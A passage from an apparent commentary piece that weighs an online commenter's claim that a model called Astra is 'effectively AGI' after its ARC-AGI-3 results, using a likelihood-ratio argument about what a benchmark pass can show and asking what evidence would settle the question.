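Some enthusiasts went much further than OpenAI. intenex called the original harness unreasonably handicapped and argued that a model which saturates the best-known test of progress towards AGI is "effectively AGI". For a pass on one test to raise the probability that a system is near AGI from 30% to 95%, systems near AGI must be about 44 times likelier to pass than systems far from it. Even if the near ones always passed, the far ones could pass only about 2% of the time. ARC-AGI-2 fell far short of that standard, and Astra's flat score on the Artificial Analysis index is another reason to doubt that ARC-AGI-3 meets it.

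intenex deserves credit for calling OpenAI's 7.8% misleading in the same comment, and for asking skeptics what Astra would still have to do to count as AGI. Marcus can point to his ten tasks. ARC Prize's condition is that people can no longer find tasks that are easy for them and hard for AI, which is a real condition but has no end date. intenex didn't say in turn what result on a future test would show that Astra had not been AGI after all.
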